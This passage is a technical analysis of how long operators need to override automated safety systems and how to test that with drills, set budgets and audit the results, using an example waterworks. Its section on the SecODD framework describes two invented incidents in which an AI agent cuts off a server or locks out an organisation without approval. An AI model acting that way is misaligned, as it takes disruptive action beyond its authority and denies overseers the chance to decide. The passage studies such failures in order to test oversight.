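They also have to count wrong responses. If operators choose the wrong remedy in a tenth of the surprise drills and do not correct it in time, the total chance of failure is:

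P = 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.19 = 0.27

More than a quarter of these responses would fail, compared with 4% in the announced drills. The difference could be much smaller at a site with different alarms, staff and equipment.

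## Setting an override budget and deciding when a machine must act instead

The engineers at the second waterworks know how much time the tank gives them and how long their operators take. Setting the override budget is now mostly subtraction:

1. Take the time available, counted from the start of the fault.
2. Subtract the cue delay and the settling time.
3. Subtract a reserve for whatever the drills and the calculation left out. The remainder is the override budget.
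4. Find the 95th percentile of override latency in the most realistic drills the works can run.
5. Compare the two. If the 95th percentile exceeds the budget, the works cannot rely on a person to stop this fault and has to change something.

For the caustic soda overdose, the first two steps give a budget of 54 − 6 − 3 = 45 minutes. In announced drills with an operator on site, the 95th percentile for recognition and decision was 38 minutes, calculated with the time-reliability formula. Execution takes another 5 minutes, so the total is 43 minutes and the works passes. If ten minutes are held in reserve, the budget falls to 35 minutes and the works fails.

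| Operator and type of drill | 95th percentile | Budget of 45 min (no reserve) | Budget of 35 min (10-min reserve) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On site, announced drills | 43 min | Passes by 2 min | Fails by 8 min |
| On site, surprise drills | 84 min | Fails by 39 min | Fails by 49 min |
| On call, announced drills | 84 min | Fails by 39 min | Fails by 49 min |

The works passes only if it uses announced drills, keeps no reserve and has somebody on site when the fault occurs.

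### How large the reserve should be

Under one method in NRC's 2016 guidance, the reserve is as long as the slowest recovery from any single credible operator error. At the waterworks, the operator might close the wrong valve. If she needs four minutes to notice that the outlet flow has not dropped, one minute to find the mistake and five to carry out the right action, the reserve is ten minutes.

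The same guidance requires every crew to take part in the test, and each crew's time plus the reserve must be shorter than the time available, which is stricter than comparing averages. If less than 30 minutes separates the time required from the time available, as it would with the two minutes at the waterworks, NRC looks more closely and expects at least two methods of checking the estimate.

The reserve should not count the same delay twice. If the trainers kept the clock running while operators corrected their mistakes, the measured times already include some recoveries, and the reserve can cover errors in the physical calculation instead. For example, if the fastest water crosses the tank in 0.25 of the mean residence time rather than 0.3, it reaches the outlet after 45 minutes instead of 54, which uses up nine of the reserve's ten minutes.

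When operators have too little time to act, engineers may be tempted to adopt assumptions that give them more. NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) describes how the Prairie Island nuclear plant discovered in 1995 that an emergency pipe could not draw enough river water for its cooling pumps. The plant decided that its operators would shut off less important uses of the water after an earthquake. To give them time, it assumed that a canal not designed to withstand earthquakes would stay usable for at least an hour after one. NRC had never reviewed that assumption and took enforcement action.

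### How often a late response is acceptable

The 95th percentile allows one response in 20 to be late. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad the harm is and how often the fault occurs:

Permitted share of late responses = tolerable frequency of harm / frequency of the fault

Suppose the dosing controller causes an overdose once in ten years. If the works accepts overdosed water reaching customers once in 200 years, it can allow 5% of responses to be late. The limit might be looser for a chemical that only spoils the taste, but it should be much tighter for one that burns people's throats. The last column uses the announced drills with an operator on site.

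| Harm tolerated once in | Share of responses that may be late | Percentile to use | Override latency at that percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 10% | 90th | 34 min |
| 200 years | 5% | 95th | 43 min |
| 1,000 years | 1% | 99th | 66 min |
| 10,000 years | 0.1% | 99.9th | 109 min |

The 90th percentile happens to fit within the 35-minute budget, so a works that chose its percentile after seeing the results could pass without improving anything. It should write down its choice before the first drill.

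The lower rows depend on the far tail of a fitted curve, and a few dozen drills provide very little evidence about the slowest response in a thousand. Some responses will also be wrong. At the rate of uncorrected errors assumed for the surprise drills, at least 10% of responses fail however long the budget is. If the harm is severe enough to require the 99th percentile or higher, the works will probably need protection that does not depend on one person.

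The choice of percentile also depends on how many sites it covers. One late response in 200 years sounds rare to the manager of a single works, but 1,000 such works would average five a year. A national regulator therefore has good reason to choose a higher percentile than a manager would.

### Four ways to repair the budget

The works can detect the fault sooner, let the operator act sooner, slow the process down or automate the first response. The table assumes a ten-minute reserve throughout and uses results from surprise drills for the operator on site and from announced drills for the one on call.

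| Remedy | Budget | 95th percentile, on site | 95th percentile, on call | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 min | 84 min | 84 min | Fails |
| Alarm at minute 1 instead of 6 | 40 min | 84 min | 84 min | Fails |
| Pre-authorised stop | 35 min | 27 min | 62 min | Passes on site only |
| Tank that always holds 2,300 m³ | 84 min | 84 min | 84 min | Just passes |
| Automatic valve closure | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply | Valve shut by about minute 9 |

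An earlier cue can gain at most six minutes here, because the cue delay is only six minutes. It would be the best remedy for the stuck acidity sensor, which left the operator with a negative time margin until a separate sensor restored her 45 minutes.

A pre-authorised stop is a written rule that the operator closes the valve at the first alarm and investigates afterwards. The figures in the table are based on an assumed shortening of the median decision time to 5 minutes on site (σ = 0.9) and 18 minutes on call (σ = 0.7). The works would have to measure both. The rule costs almost nothing to introduce but suits only processes that can tolerate a needless stop.

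A larger tank would give everybody more time. If it held at least 2,300 cubic metres, nearly twice the present volume, the fastest water would take at least 0.3 × 2,300 / 400 hours, or about 104 minutes, to reach the outlet. Building one is expensive, and walls that force the water along a longer path through the existing tank might work as well. If they raised the factor from 0.3 to 0.6, the time available would be 108 minutes. The works could also combine a larger tank with the pre-authorised stop, in which case 1,800 cubic metres would be enough for the operator on call.

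Automatic closure is the only one of the four that works equally well day and night. If the valve is set to close by minute 9, an operator on site still has time to check it and close it by hand if it sticks.

### Minimum times in nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers have long used a table of minimum times to decide whether an action may be left to a person. ANS's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994) allowed a plant's safety analysis to rely on an operator's action only if the design gave the operator at least the minimum time. Otherwise, engineers had to automate the action or change the design to give the operator more time, as the waterworks would by enlarging its tank.

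*A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2014) reproduces the minimum times for pressurised water reactors. Here n is the number of separate manipulations, such as turning a switch.

| Expected frequency of the event, per reactor | Diagnosis | Action | Total for one manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least once in 10 years | 5 min | 1 + n min | 7 min |
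| Once in 10 to 100 years | 10 min | 3 + n min | 14 min |
| Once in 100 to 1,000,000 years | 20 min | 5 + n min | 26 min |

The times come from simulator measurements and represent the 95% level. Rarer events get more time, presumably because crews find them harder to recognise. The diagnosis time starts at the alarm, so a plant with a late alarm has to add the cue delay. ANS meant the figures as minimums for designers. They are not targets for procedures or training, and a crew that can act in three minutes should not wait for seven.

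Besides a minimum time for the operator to act, the 1984 edition, which NRC quotes in its notice, required that one wrong manipulation by the operator not push the plant beyond its design requirements. If a single error could do that, designers could not rely on the operator, even if she had an hour to act.

A fixed time set without such categories can be too long or too short. Lee and colleagues report that South Korean safety analyses assumed no operator action in the first 30 minutes of many different events. For a break in the letdown line, a pipe that carries water out of the reactor's cooling circuit, the 1994 criteria would have allowed credit for operator action after 7 minutes. The American design on which the Korean plants were based put the same break in a rarer category and received credit after 10 minutes, less than the 14 in the table. Lee and colleagues work for a reactor design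 company, which gains safety margin on paper from shorter times, but they say that somebody should first verify whether the criteria suit the Korean plants.

This table would underestimate the waterworks' response time. For an overdose expected once in ten years that takes two manipulations to correct, it gives 5 + 1 + 2 = 8 minutes, but the works' own surprise drills gave 84. With 45 minutes available, the works would wrongly conclude from the table that manual action was fast enough. Reactor crews are always on site and practise in simulators, while the waterworks has a single operator, who may be asleep at home. The 1994 edition is also no longer active, having been replaced by the 2019 edition, which ANS lists as reaffirmed in October 2024.

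A case at the Salem plant in New Jersey shows what evidence NRC expects. After a pipe break, Salem's emergency pumps first draw water from a storage tank, and operators must switch them to water collected inside the building before the tank runs out. In 1996 the plant changed the procedure, leaving operators 11.3 minutes to make the switch. NRC rejected the justification. The hardest case was a valve that failed to close automatically, but the plant's simulator could not reproduce that failure, so the timed crews had never performed the extra steps it required. The analysis also made no allowance for mistakes.

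### When an alarm counts as protection

Chemical plants and refineries face a similar question with alarms. An alarm alerts an operator to something that needs a timely response. Fialkowski, Garcia and Sands describe a safety alarm as one that also has a measure of how much risk it reduces. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* allows an alarm with an operator response to be credited with reducing risk by a factor of up to 10. This protection depends on the sensor, the alarm, the operator and the equipment she uses, so even a perfect response doesn't count if the valve she needs is jammed.

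Companies usually also require that the operator have a minimum time to respond. This is typically 10 to 15 minutes if the operator can act from the control room, according to *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer*, a post on The Petro Solutions' industry blog. The operator also has to be present whenever the fault might occur, which rules out sites without continuous staffing and operators who are busy elsewhere, such as unloading a tanker. No regulator or standards body is known to have set the 10 to 15 minutes as a general rule.

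The minimum works best as a quick way to rule out cases where operators have no chance of responding in time. A plant can meet it and still have operators who usually respond too late. If the waterworks had only 15 minutes for the whole response, for example, its on-site operators would have 10 minutes to recognize the problem and decide what to do, and about 60% of them would be late even in announced drills.

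The factor of 10 is a more demanding test, since the response must succeed at least nine times out of ten. In the surprise drills, 27% of responses were wrong or late, even with the full 45 minutes, so the response reduces risk by a factor of 1 / 0.27, or less than 4. The safety analysis should use 4, and other safeguards should provide the rest of the protection.

### Who should act first

Some engineers and researchers want to keep a person able to intervene, others would limit what the automation can do, and others would let an independent automatic system act first. Most plants can combine all three, so they mainly disagree about which one the safety case should depend on.

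Sharma and Pursiainen argue for human intervention because AI copes badly with events unlike its training data. In a crisis its designers did not foresee, a model may do nothing or repeat an earlier response, and people are better at seeing that the problem has changed. They concede that stress and too much information also impair people's judgement, and they leave the fastest tasks to machines. Their argument rests on earlier literature and includes no response times, so it supports having a person available but does not show that the person would be fast enough.

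Limiting the automation can remove the deadline. If the dangerous concentration is twice the normal one, a pump that cannot deliver more than 1.8 times the normal dose cannot cause the harm, whatever the controller commands. Sharma and Pursiainen cite an ISO report on AI and functional safety that discusses a related arrangement, with conventional safety functions around AI-controlled equipment. But a limit also blocks correct commands that exceed it. If the river turns unusually acidic after a storm and the works needs 2.5 times the normal dose, somebody has to lift the limit by hand.

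The case for automatic protection rests on reliability. In *Item B-17*, a 1982 analysis, the nuclear regulator NRC assumed that automatic safety controls fail once in 10,000 demands, and that trained operators fail once in 100 under the stress of the first response and once in 1,000 later. NRC thought its overall result could be wrong by a factor of 10 to 100. It estimated that automating more of the operators' actions would cost $72 million across 143 plants. Despite the assumed gap in reliability, NRC closed the matter in 2000 without new requirements. It reasoned that better training, simulators and emergency procedures, along with risk studies of each plant, had dealt with the concern.

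An automatic backup helps only if the original fault does not affect it too. NRC (2024) accepts either a manual action or a second automatic system as the backup for a digital safety system, provided that the same defect is unlikely to disable both the safety system and its backup. Manual controls should connect downstream of the equipment that may fail. At the waterworks, the switch that closes the outlet valve should therefore be wired directly to the valve, and the automatic closure needs its own sensor and controller.

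False trips are the main drawback of automatic protection. If the automatic valve closes needlessly twice a year and a real overdose happens once in ten years, the works has 20 false closures for every useful one. That is tolerable as long as the downstream reservoir can supply customers for nine hours. On a grid like Spain's in 2025, an unnecessary trip can help cause the accident it should prevent. Frequent false trips also lead staff to switch the protection off, as truck drivers do with their brake assistants.

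Voting between sensors reduces the problem. Suppose each of three sensors wrongly reads high 1% of the time, and the valve closes only if at least two agree:

Chance of a false trip = 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.0003

That is 0.03% instead of 1%. If each sensor also misses 1% of real overdoses, the chance of missing one falls to 0.03% too. Both results require the sensors to fail independently, which they won't if a technician calibrated all three with the same faulty solution.

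An automatic system can also complete only part of an action. The NRC warns that an operator may need longer to sort out a partial response with a false sign of success than no response. If the outlet valve jams half open while the screen shows it closed, the operator has no reason to intervene. A flow meter behind the valve would show her what had happened.

The worst arrangement is to rely on an override that cannot happen in time. If the on-call operator at the waterworks needs 84 minutes and the budget is 35, a procedure that names her as the safeguard does not protect customers. It makes the plant look protected, so nobody pays for the automatic valve, and it gives investigators somebody to blame after an accident. The works should still keep her override, because she may be able to limit the harm even if she is too late to prevent the first of it, and she may notice a fault that the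 valve's designers never considered. But the calculation for the night should not count her override as protection.

Once the valve closes automatically, she no longer has to stop an overdose within 35 minutes of a surprise alarm. She has up to nine hours to find out what happened and decide when to reopen the valve, and a slow decision does no harm until the reservoir runs low.

### What the law and the standards require

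The EU's AI Act covers AI used as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Article 14 requires providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively and stop them in a safe state. Sharma and Pursiainen add that the measures may include built-in limits that the system cannot override, and that the people in charge need competence, training and authority. A dosing controller without AI would fall outside the Act.

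These duties do not apply yet. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law of July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, including critical infrastructure, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight to be effective but sets no time limit for an override. Oversight is hard to call effective if nobody can reach the stop button in time. An operator with an override budget and drill results that meet it would have much better evidence of compliance than one with only a stop button.

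ISO/IEC TS 8200, the technical specification on controllability, covers whether people can observe the system, how control passes to them, how the system reacts to uncertainty and how engineers verify these. Neither ISO's summary nor Sharma and Pursiainen's account mentions a time limit. In December 2025, CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and other agencies published joint principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers and equipment that control physical processes. The principles call for human oversight and failsafes but are not known to set a response time.

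A single override budget for all infrastructure would be hard to justify. Ten minutes would be too long for a power grid and needlessly strict for a tank that takes a day to empty. The ten-second rule for automated lane keeping is possible because the cars and roads it covers are fairly similar. A regulator could more sensibly require each infrastructure operator to calculate its own budget, publish the percentile and reserve it used, and show that staff meet the budget.

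### The Right-to-Override proposal

People who live with automated systems usually have no way to stop them. Mushkani (2025), in *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems*, proposes giving city authorities and residents a formal role when automation in power supply, buildings or traffic signals treats some people badly. The proposal has three levels:

| Level | Who may act | Grounds | Longest duration |
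|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The engineer on duty | Immediate risk to safety | 4 hours |
| 2 | A designated municipal official | Unfairness, poor accessibility or poor service beyond an agreed threshold | 72 hours |
| 3 | A standing board with community members | Serious, persistent or systemic effects | 30 days |

Any resident may ask for an override, but only the people listed in the table can order one. They may switch only to a fallback that the city has already tested, such as fixed traffic-light timings with a walk phase in every cycle. Each override produces a public notice and a report.

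One of the thresholds compares the harm to a protected group with the harm to everyone else. In a power shortage, analysts divide each group's unserved energy by its demand, then divide the protected group's result by everyone else's. A ratio of 1 means equal treatment. Mushkani suggests intervening at 1.2 but leaves the final figure to each city.

He tested the idea in three simulations. In the power shortage, the share of demand that went unmet was 5.61 times as high for people with medical or accessibility needs as for other customers. The override cut that ratio to 0.69. The total shortfall stayed at 76.5 megawatt-hours, but other customers' part of it rose from 26.8 to 62.3 megawatt-hours. In a community centre, the override kept the heating on for older visitors, which spared them two uncomfortable hours and used about 1% more energy. At traffic lights, it cut the median pedestrian's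 wait from 90 seconds to 56 and delayed the average vehicle by 6 seconds.

These results show what the fallbacks can do under favourable conditions. The data are synthetic, each simulation always gives the same result for the same settings, and the original controllers already disadvantaged the groups that the override then helped. The simulations also contain no override latency, because crossing a threshold triggers the fallback directly, without an engineer having to notice a warning, doubt it and phone a supervisor.

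The time limits also cap how long an override may last but don't set how soon it must begin. This hardly matters for slow harms. If pedestrians near a home for the elderly wait too long at every crossing, a board that meets next week can still help. But for an overdose at the waterworks, a Level 1 stop that starts after 84 minutes would comply with the four-hour limit and still come too late.

The limit could even be dangerous when it expires. Repairs can take weeks, as they did in Minot. If a duty engineer's authority ends after four hours while the controller is still broken, the automation will resume unless somebody extends that authority first. A city that adopts the proposal should therefore add a start limit for Level 1, based on each process's override budget, and let the stop continue until somebody has checked that the system is safe to restart.

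## Testing the budget before and during service

With a pre-authorised stop, an operator on site at the second waterworks should be able to command the outlet valve to close within the 35-minute budget. This estimate is based on a calculation, an assumed decision time and drills of separate stages. Before the works relies on it, engineers should run the whole sequence in the real plant, from the fault to the safe state, enough times to show how often it succeeds.

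### A complete acceptance test

Under an Idaho National Laboratory protocol for digital control-room upgrades, engineers confirm the affected manual actions, the scenarios, the displays and the time available for each action before the trial begins.

The works can't overdose real water, so it simulates an overdose. A technician moves the alarm's sensor from the pipe to a bottle of alkaline test solution. The dose stays normal because the dosing controller uses a separate sensor. Water takes five minutes to flow from the dosing point to the alarm's sensor, so the test clock starts five minutes before the technician moves it. The downstream reservoir is full, so the test can include actually closing the outlet valve.

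| Event | Minute | Source of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated fault begins | 0 | Test leader |
| Alarm appears (the cue) | 6 | Alarm log |
| Operator acknowledges it | 7 | Alarm log |
| Operator decides to close the valve | 14 | Observer, checked with her afterwards |
| Operator sends the command | 19 | Control-system log |
| Valve starts to move | 19.5 | Position sensor |
| Flow at the outlet stops (the safe state) | 22 | Flow meter |

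The override latency is 19 − 6 = 13 minutes, well within the budget. The time to safe override is 22 minutes, which left 32 minutes before overdosed water would have reached the outlet.

These times come from several devices, so the devices' clocks have to agree. If the alarm log's clock is two minutes fast, the alarm is recorded at minute 8 instead of minute 6, and the latency appears to be 11 minutes instead of 13. Before the test, an engineer can check the clocks by triggering one harmless signal that every system logs, then comparing the timestamps.

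The flow meter is there because a valve's "closed" light may be wrong. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the mechanical engineers' code for nuclear plants requires staff to watch such valves in person at least once every two years to check that the remote indicator is accurate. The NRC also wants plants to back up the lights with other readings, such as flow.

The test also covers operation after the override is complete. WECC's *Loss of Control Center Functionality*, the British Columbia version of a NERC standard, gives grid operators at most two hours to move to a backup when they lose their main control centre. Every year, they must test the move, measure how long it takes, and then run the backup for at least two continuous hours. Leaving out the transition time is a "high" severity violation, the second highest of four levels. The main system and the backup must not depend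 on each other.

At the waterworks, staff should run the dosing by hand until they have an acceptable sample. They should also restart the controller while the valve is still closed, because some controllers resume their last automatic command after a restart, which could reopen the valve. They should return the plant to automatic only after both steps.

### Passing the button and failing the test

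A monthly test of the close button would cover only the last three of the 22 minutes, so the works would pass it even if the alarm were switched off and nobody were on shift.

An oil pipeline near Marshall, Michigan, ruptured on 25 July 2010 and released about 800,000 gallons of crude oil. According to PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety Requirement of Valve Installation and Minimum Rupture Detection Standards* (2022), a rule from the US pipeline safety regulator, the control room received the first indications within minutes. The operating company, Enbridge, took 18 hours to confirm the rupture, then isolated the pipe immediately with remote-control valves. Testing the valves alone would not have revealed the delay in confirming the rupture.

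Six weeks later, a gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, California, killing eight people. The pipe ruptured at 6:11 p.m. The company confirmed the rupture at 7:25 and isolated the pipe at 7:46. Only 21 of the 95 minutes between rupture and isolation came after the confirmation.

PHMSA now requires companies to close the valves on most new large pipelines within 30 minutes of identifying a rupture. Both companies would have met this limit in 2010 because it excludes the time taken to identify the rupture. The rule requires written procedures for identifying ruptures but sets no time limit for that stage. A utility that adopts the 30-minute limit should start counting at the first alarm.

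The drill that goes with this rule is still a good model. eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, sets it out for gas pipelines with valves that staff close by hand. Each year the company picks a valve at random, simulates the worst conditions for that place and documents each phase of the response. If the drill takes too long, the company must have other shut-off measures in place within seven days. Closing the valve a quarter of the way is normally enough for the drill, which limits the disruption, but the company has to count the time it would take to close the valve fully. If a handwheel takes five minutes for the first quarter, that may be 20 minutes.

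The same regulations require only a yearly check that the remote shutdown device at a compressor station "functions properly", which is a stop-button test.

### SecODD's pass rule

*SecODD* bases a pass rule on the probability that a qualified override happens within a time limit, τ_O. A system passes if the 95th percentile of override latency is at most τ_O and two people have approved every high-impact action. At the waterworks, τ_O would be the 35-minute override budget.

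The word "qualified" needs a definition before the first drill. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists what overseers need to act: authority, skill, willingness, a correct understanding of the situation and coordination with anyone who shares the job. A trainee who spots the overdose at once but has no login for the valve is not qualified.

Pooling all the results can hide bad hours. Suppose that 90% of the drills take place by day, where 99% of responses are in time, and 10% at night, where 60% are:

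Share in time = 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.951

The works passes even though the night shift misses the budget in four out of ten cases. *SecODD* defines the probability for a given time and state of the automation, so the works should apply the pass rule to each shift separately.

*SecODD* has further measures for what surrounds the override:

| Measure | What it covers | Condition |
|---|---|---|
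| Override viability score | Whether an override is possible in practice | No formula given |
| Evidence completeness | Share of the required records available after an incident | At least 0.95 |
| Recovery completion time | From the start of a rollback to the restored safe state | Within its own budget |
| Dual-channel halt | Stopping the automation through two independent channels | Works, and reduces what the automation is allowed to do |

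If a recovery rehearsal fails or takes too long, the automation loses its authority to act alone until it passes a new test.

Two invented incidents illustrate the rules. In one, an agent mistakes an approved data migration for ransomware and cuts off a server that customers depend on. Staff override it in time, the records are complete and the rollback works. The agent still fails, because nobody had told it about the migration and it should not have acted without that information. In the other, a clock drifts after maintenance, so valid one-time passwords stop working. The agent takes the failed logins for an attack and locks out a whole organisation. It alerts people only after the lockout, so they have no chance to approve it.

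The passes and failures follow from the assumptions in these scenarios. *SecODD* contains no measurements from a working security centre, and its thresholds are defaults that each organisation has to calibrate. It also leaves open how many drills the 95th percentile should be based on.

### How many drills are enough

Suppose that exactly 95% of overrides meet the budget. The chance that n independent drills all succeed is 0.95^n, which falls below 5% at the 59th drill:

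0.95^59 = 0.048

Anything worse than 95% would produce a flawless series of 59 even more rarely. After 59 drills without a miss, the works can therefore say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of overrides meet the budget. Twenty drills without a miss support much less:

0.05^(1/20) = 0.86

With the same confidence, the works could claim only that about 86% of overrides are in time.

The method goes back to the statistician Samuel Wilks in 1941. *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017) lists sample sizes for series without a miss, and *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) gives a more general formula that also covers series where some misses are allowed.

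| Share of overrides in time (95% confidence) | Misses allowed | Drills needed |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 0 | 29 |
| At least 95% | 0 | 59 |
| At least 95% | 1 | 93 |
| At least 95% | 2 | 124 |
| At least 99% | 0 | 299 |

The first row would support crediting the operator with a tenfold risk reduction.

With 20 drills, a 95th percentile taken directly from the recorded times depends on the one or two slowest runs. *Probabilistic risk bounds* warns that such estimates are very imprecise below about 100 observations.

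Even a works that completes 99% of its overrides in time has only a 55% chance of getting through 59 drills without a miss. Allowing two misses in 124 drills raises its chance of passing to 87%, but takes about twice as many drills. The works has to choose its plan beforehand, because extending a series after a miss makes it easier to pass. If a works with exactly 95% of its overrides in time planned 59 drills and extended the series to 93 after one miss, it would pass 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

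Later runs can be slower than the slowest of the 59. There is an even chance that a second series of 59 will contain a slower run. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) checked the formula on 1,000 simulated samples of 59 and found good agreement, but stressed that the method does not exclude rare violations of a safety limit.

### Why one crew cannot supply all 59

The formula assumes that every drill has the same chance of failure and that one result does not affect the next. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) explicitly makes the equal-chance assumption for convenience in testing software, but the assumption is usually wrong for people. Fifty-nine drills with one quick crew do not show how quickly other crews would respond. The crew also learns from each drill, so its later results reflect practice.

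A formula from survey research gives a rough idea of the loss:

Effective number of drills = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of drills, m is the number per crew, and ρ measures how similar one crew's results are, from 0 (no more alike than different crews' results) to 1 (identical). If four crews do 15 drills each and ρ is 0.3, the 60 drills provide about as much evidence as 12 independent ones. Even with no misses, they would support a claimed success rate of only about 77%.

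Most small utilities will never run 59 independent drills. At six surprise drills a year, that would take nearly ten years, and the staff and software would have changed by then. A small utility can instead make a weaker claim, pool results with plants that have the same equipment and staffing, or install automatic protection so that it no longer depends on the claim.

### Combining different kinds of evidence

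Engineers can collect some of the evidence more cheaply by testing the stages separately. They can run dozens of partial tests on a sensor or valve in a month. They can also use simulator runs to measure recognition and decision times for many operators, then run a few complete tests to check whether the stages work together. In an older programme to validate a nuclear plant's emergency procedures, OEI combined real-time simulator runs, talk-throughs of steps the simulator could not reproduce, and operator questionnaires.

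The works cannot simply add up the runs. Forty simulator runs, 15 valve tests and four real alarms make 59 events but not 59 overrides. It has to estimate each stage and combine the estimates. Suppose that the sensor and alarm work 99% of the time, the operator responds correctly and in time in 96% of cases, and the valve closes in 98%. If these failures are independent:

Chance that everything works = 0.99 × 0.96 × 0.98 = 0.93

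The whole override would fail a 95% test even though each stage would pass one on its own. The calculation also has to include the uncertainty in each percentage.

Real events deserve the closest study. When a pipeline accident involves closing one of the new valves, PHMSA requires the company to analyse the actual response time and, within 90 days, complete a summary that a senior executive must sign. A waterworks should do the same for every real override, including those that went well, because reviewing only the failures would make its operators look slower than they are. If real responses are consistently slower than drills under similar conditions, the works should base its budget check on the real responses.

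### When to test again

A test result applies to the plant as it was on that day.

| Change | What it may affect | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New controller software or AI model | Faults, displays, response to commands | The complete test, and the drills if the operator's task has changed |
| New alarm, wording or set point | Cue delay, recognition | Sensor-to-alarm test and simulator runs |
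| Fewer staff, new shifts or new operators | Decision, execution | Drills with the smallest crew |
| Higher flow, less storage or a stricter limit | Time available | The budget calculation, then the comparison with measured times |
| New remote link, phone system or login | Reaching the operator, execution | A drill from the operator's home, including loss of the link |

A process change can shrink the budget without affecting the operators. If the peak flow at the second waterworks rises from 400 to 500 cubic metres an hour, overdosed water reaches the outlet after 43 minutes instead of 54. After the same deductions and the ten-minute reserve, the budget is 24 minutes. The works now fails because the 95th percentile with the pre-authorised stop was 27 minutes.

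Small changes are easy to overlook. eCFR's *Control room management*, a rule for pipelines that carry hazardous liquids, requires staff to compare the displays with the equipment whenever they add or move field equipment. They must also check safety alarm set points at least once a year and list safety-related points with inhibited alarms or manually forced values every month. WECC gives grid operators 60 days to update their backup plan after a change. It is safer, though, to finish retesting a changed alarm or controller before it goes into service.

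Frequent AI updates make the budget harder to test. If a supplier replaces the model every three months and the works runs six drills a year, each version is tested in only one or two drills. The works can delay updates, or it can keep the alarm, the valve and their controls separate from the model so that most of the earlier evidence remains valid after an update.

### A record for each test

The example continues the acceptance test above.

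| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Fault and harm | Caustic soda overdose; customers receive overdosed water |
| Time available, cue delay, settling time, reserve | 54, 6, 3 and 10 min |
| Override budget and percentile | 35 min, 95th |
| Versions | Controller software, AI model if any, alarm list, procedure |
| Conditions | Night, one operator, peak flow, unannounced |
| Person and attempt | Operator C, first attempt at this fault |
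| Times of the seven events | 0, 6, 7, 14, 19, 19.5 and 22 min |
| Result | Correct action; latency 13 min; within budget |
| Problems | Login expired, which cost 2 min |
| Fallback and return | Manual dose acceptable; valve stayed closed when the controller restarted |
| Place in the series | Drill 12 of 59, no misses |
| Next test | After any listed change, and within 12 months |

Failed and abandoned runs belong in the same series as successful ones. If an AI system controls part of the plant, the plant should keep the logs where that system cannot rewrite them, as *SecODD* requires.

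### Signs of a budget met only on paper

Thapa and colleagues found in their survey that the person nominally in charge of an AI system may have no effective control of it during an incident. An auditor can look for these signs:

- The clock starts when somebody acknowledges the alarm or confirms the fault.
- The records contain "passed" but no times, or only an average.
- All the drills took place on weekday mornings, or with the same crew.
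- The works claims that 95% of overrides are in time but reports 100 drills without a miss. At exactly 95%, that would happen about once in 170 such series, so the works is either much better than it claims or is leaving out its failures.
- The reserve shrank, or the time available grew, shortly after a failed drill.
- The person named in the procedure lacks the login, the key or the permission to stop the process.
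- Somebody has silenced the alarm that is supposed to start the response.
- The latest test is older than the current software.
- The automation can complete an irreversible action before anyone could read the alert.

The auditor can check several of these at once by asking for a drill on a randomly chosen night shift. Only the person responsible for safety on that shift knows in advance.
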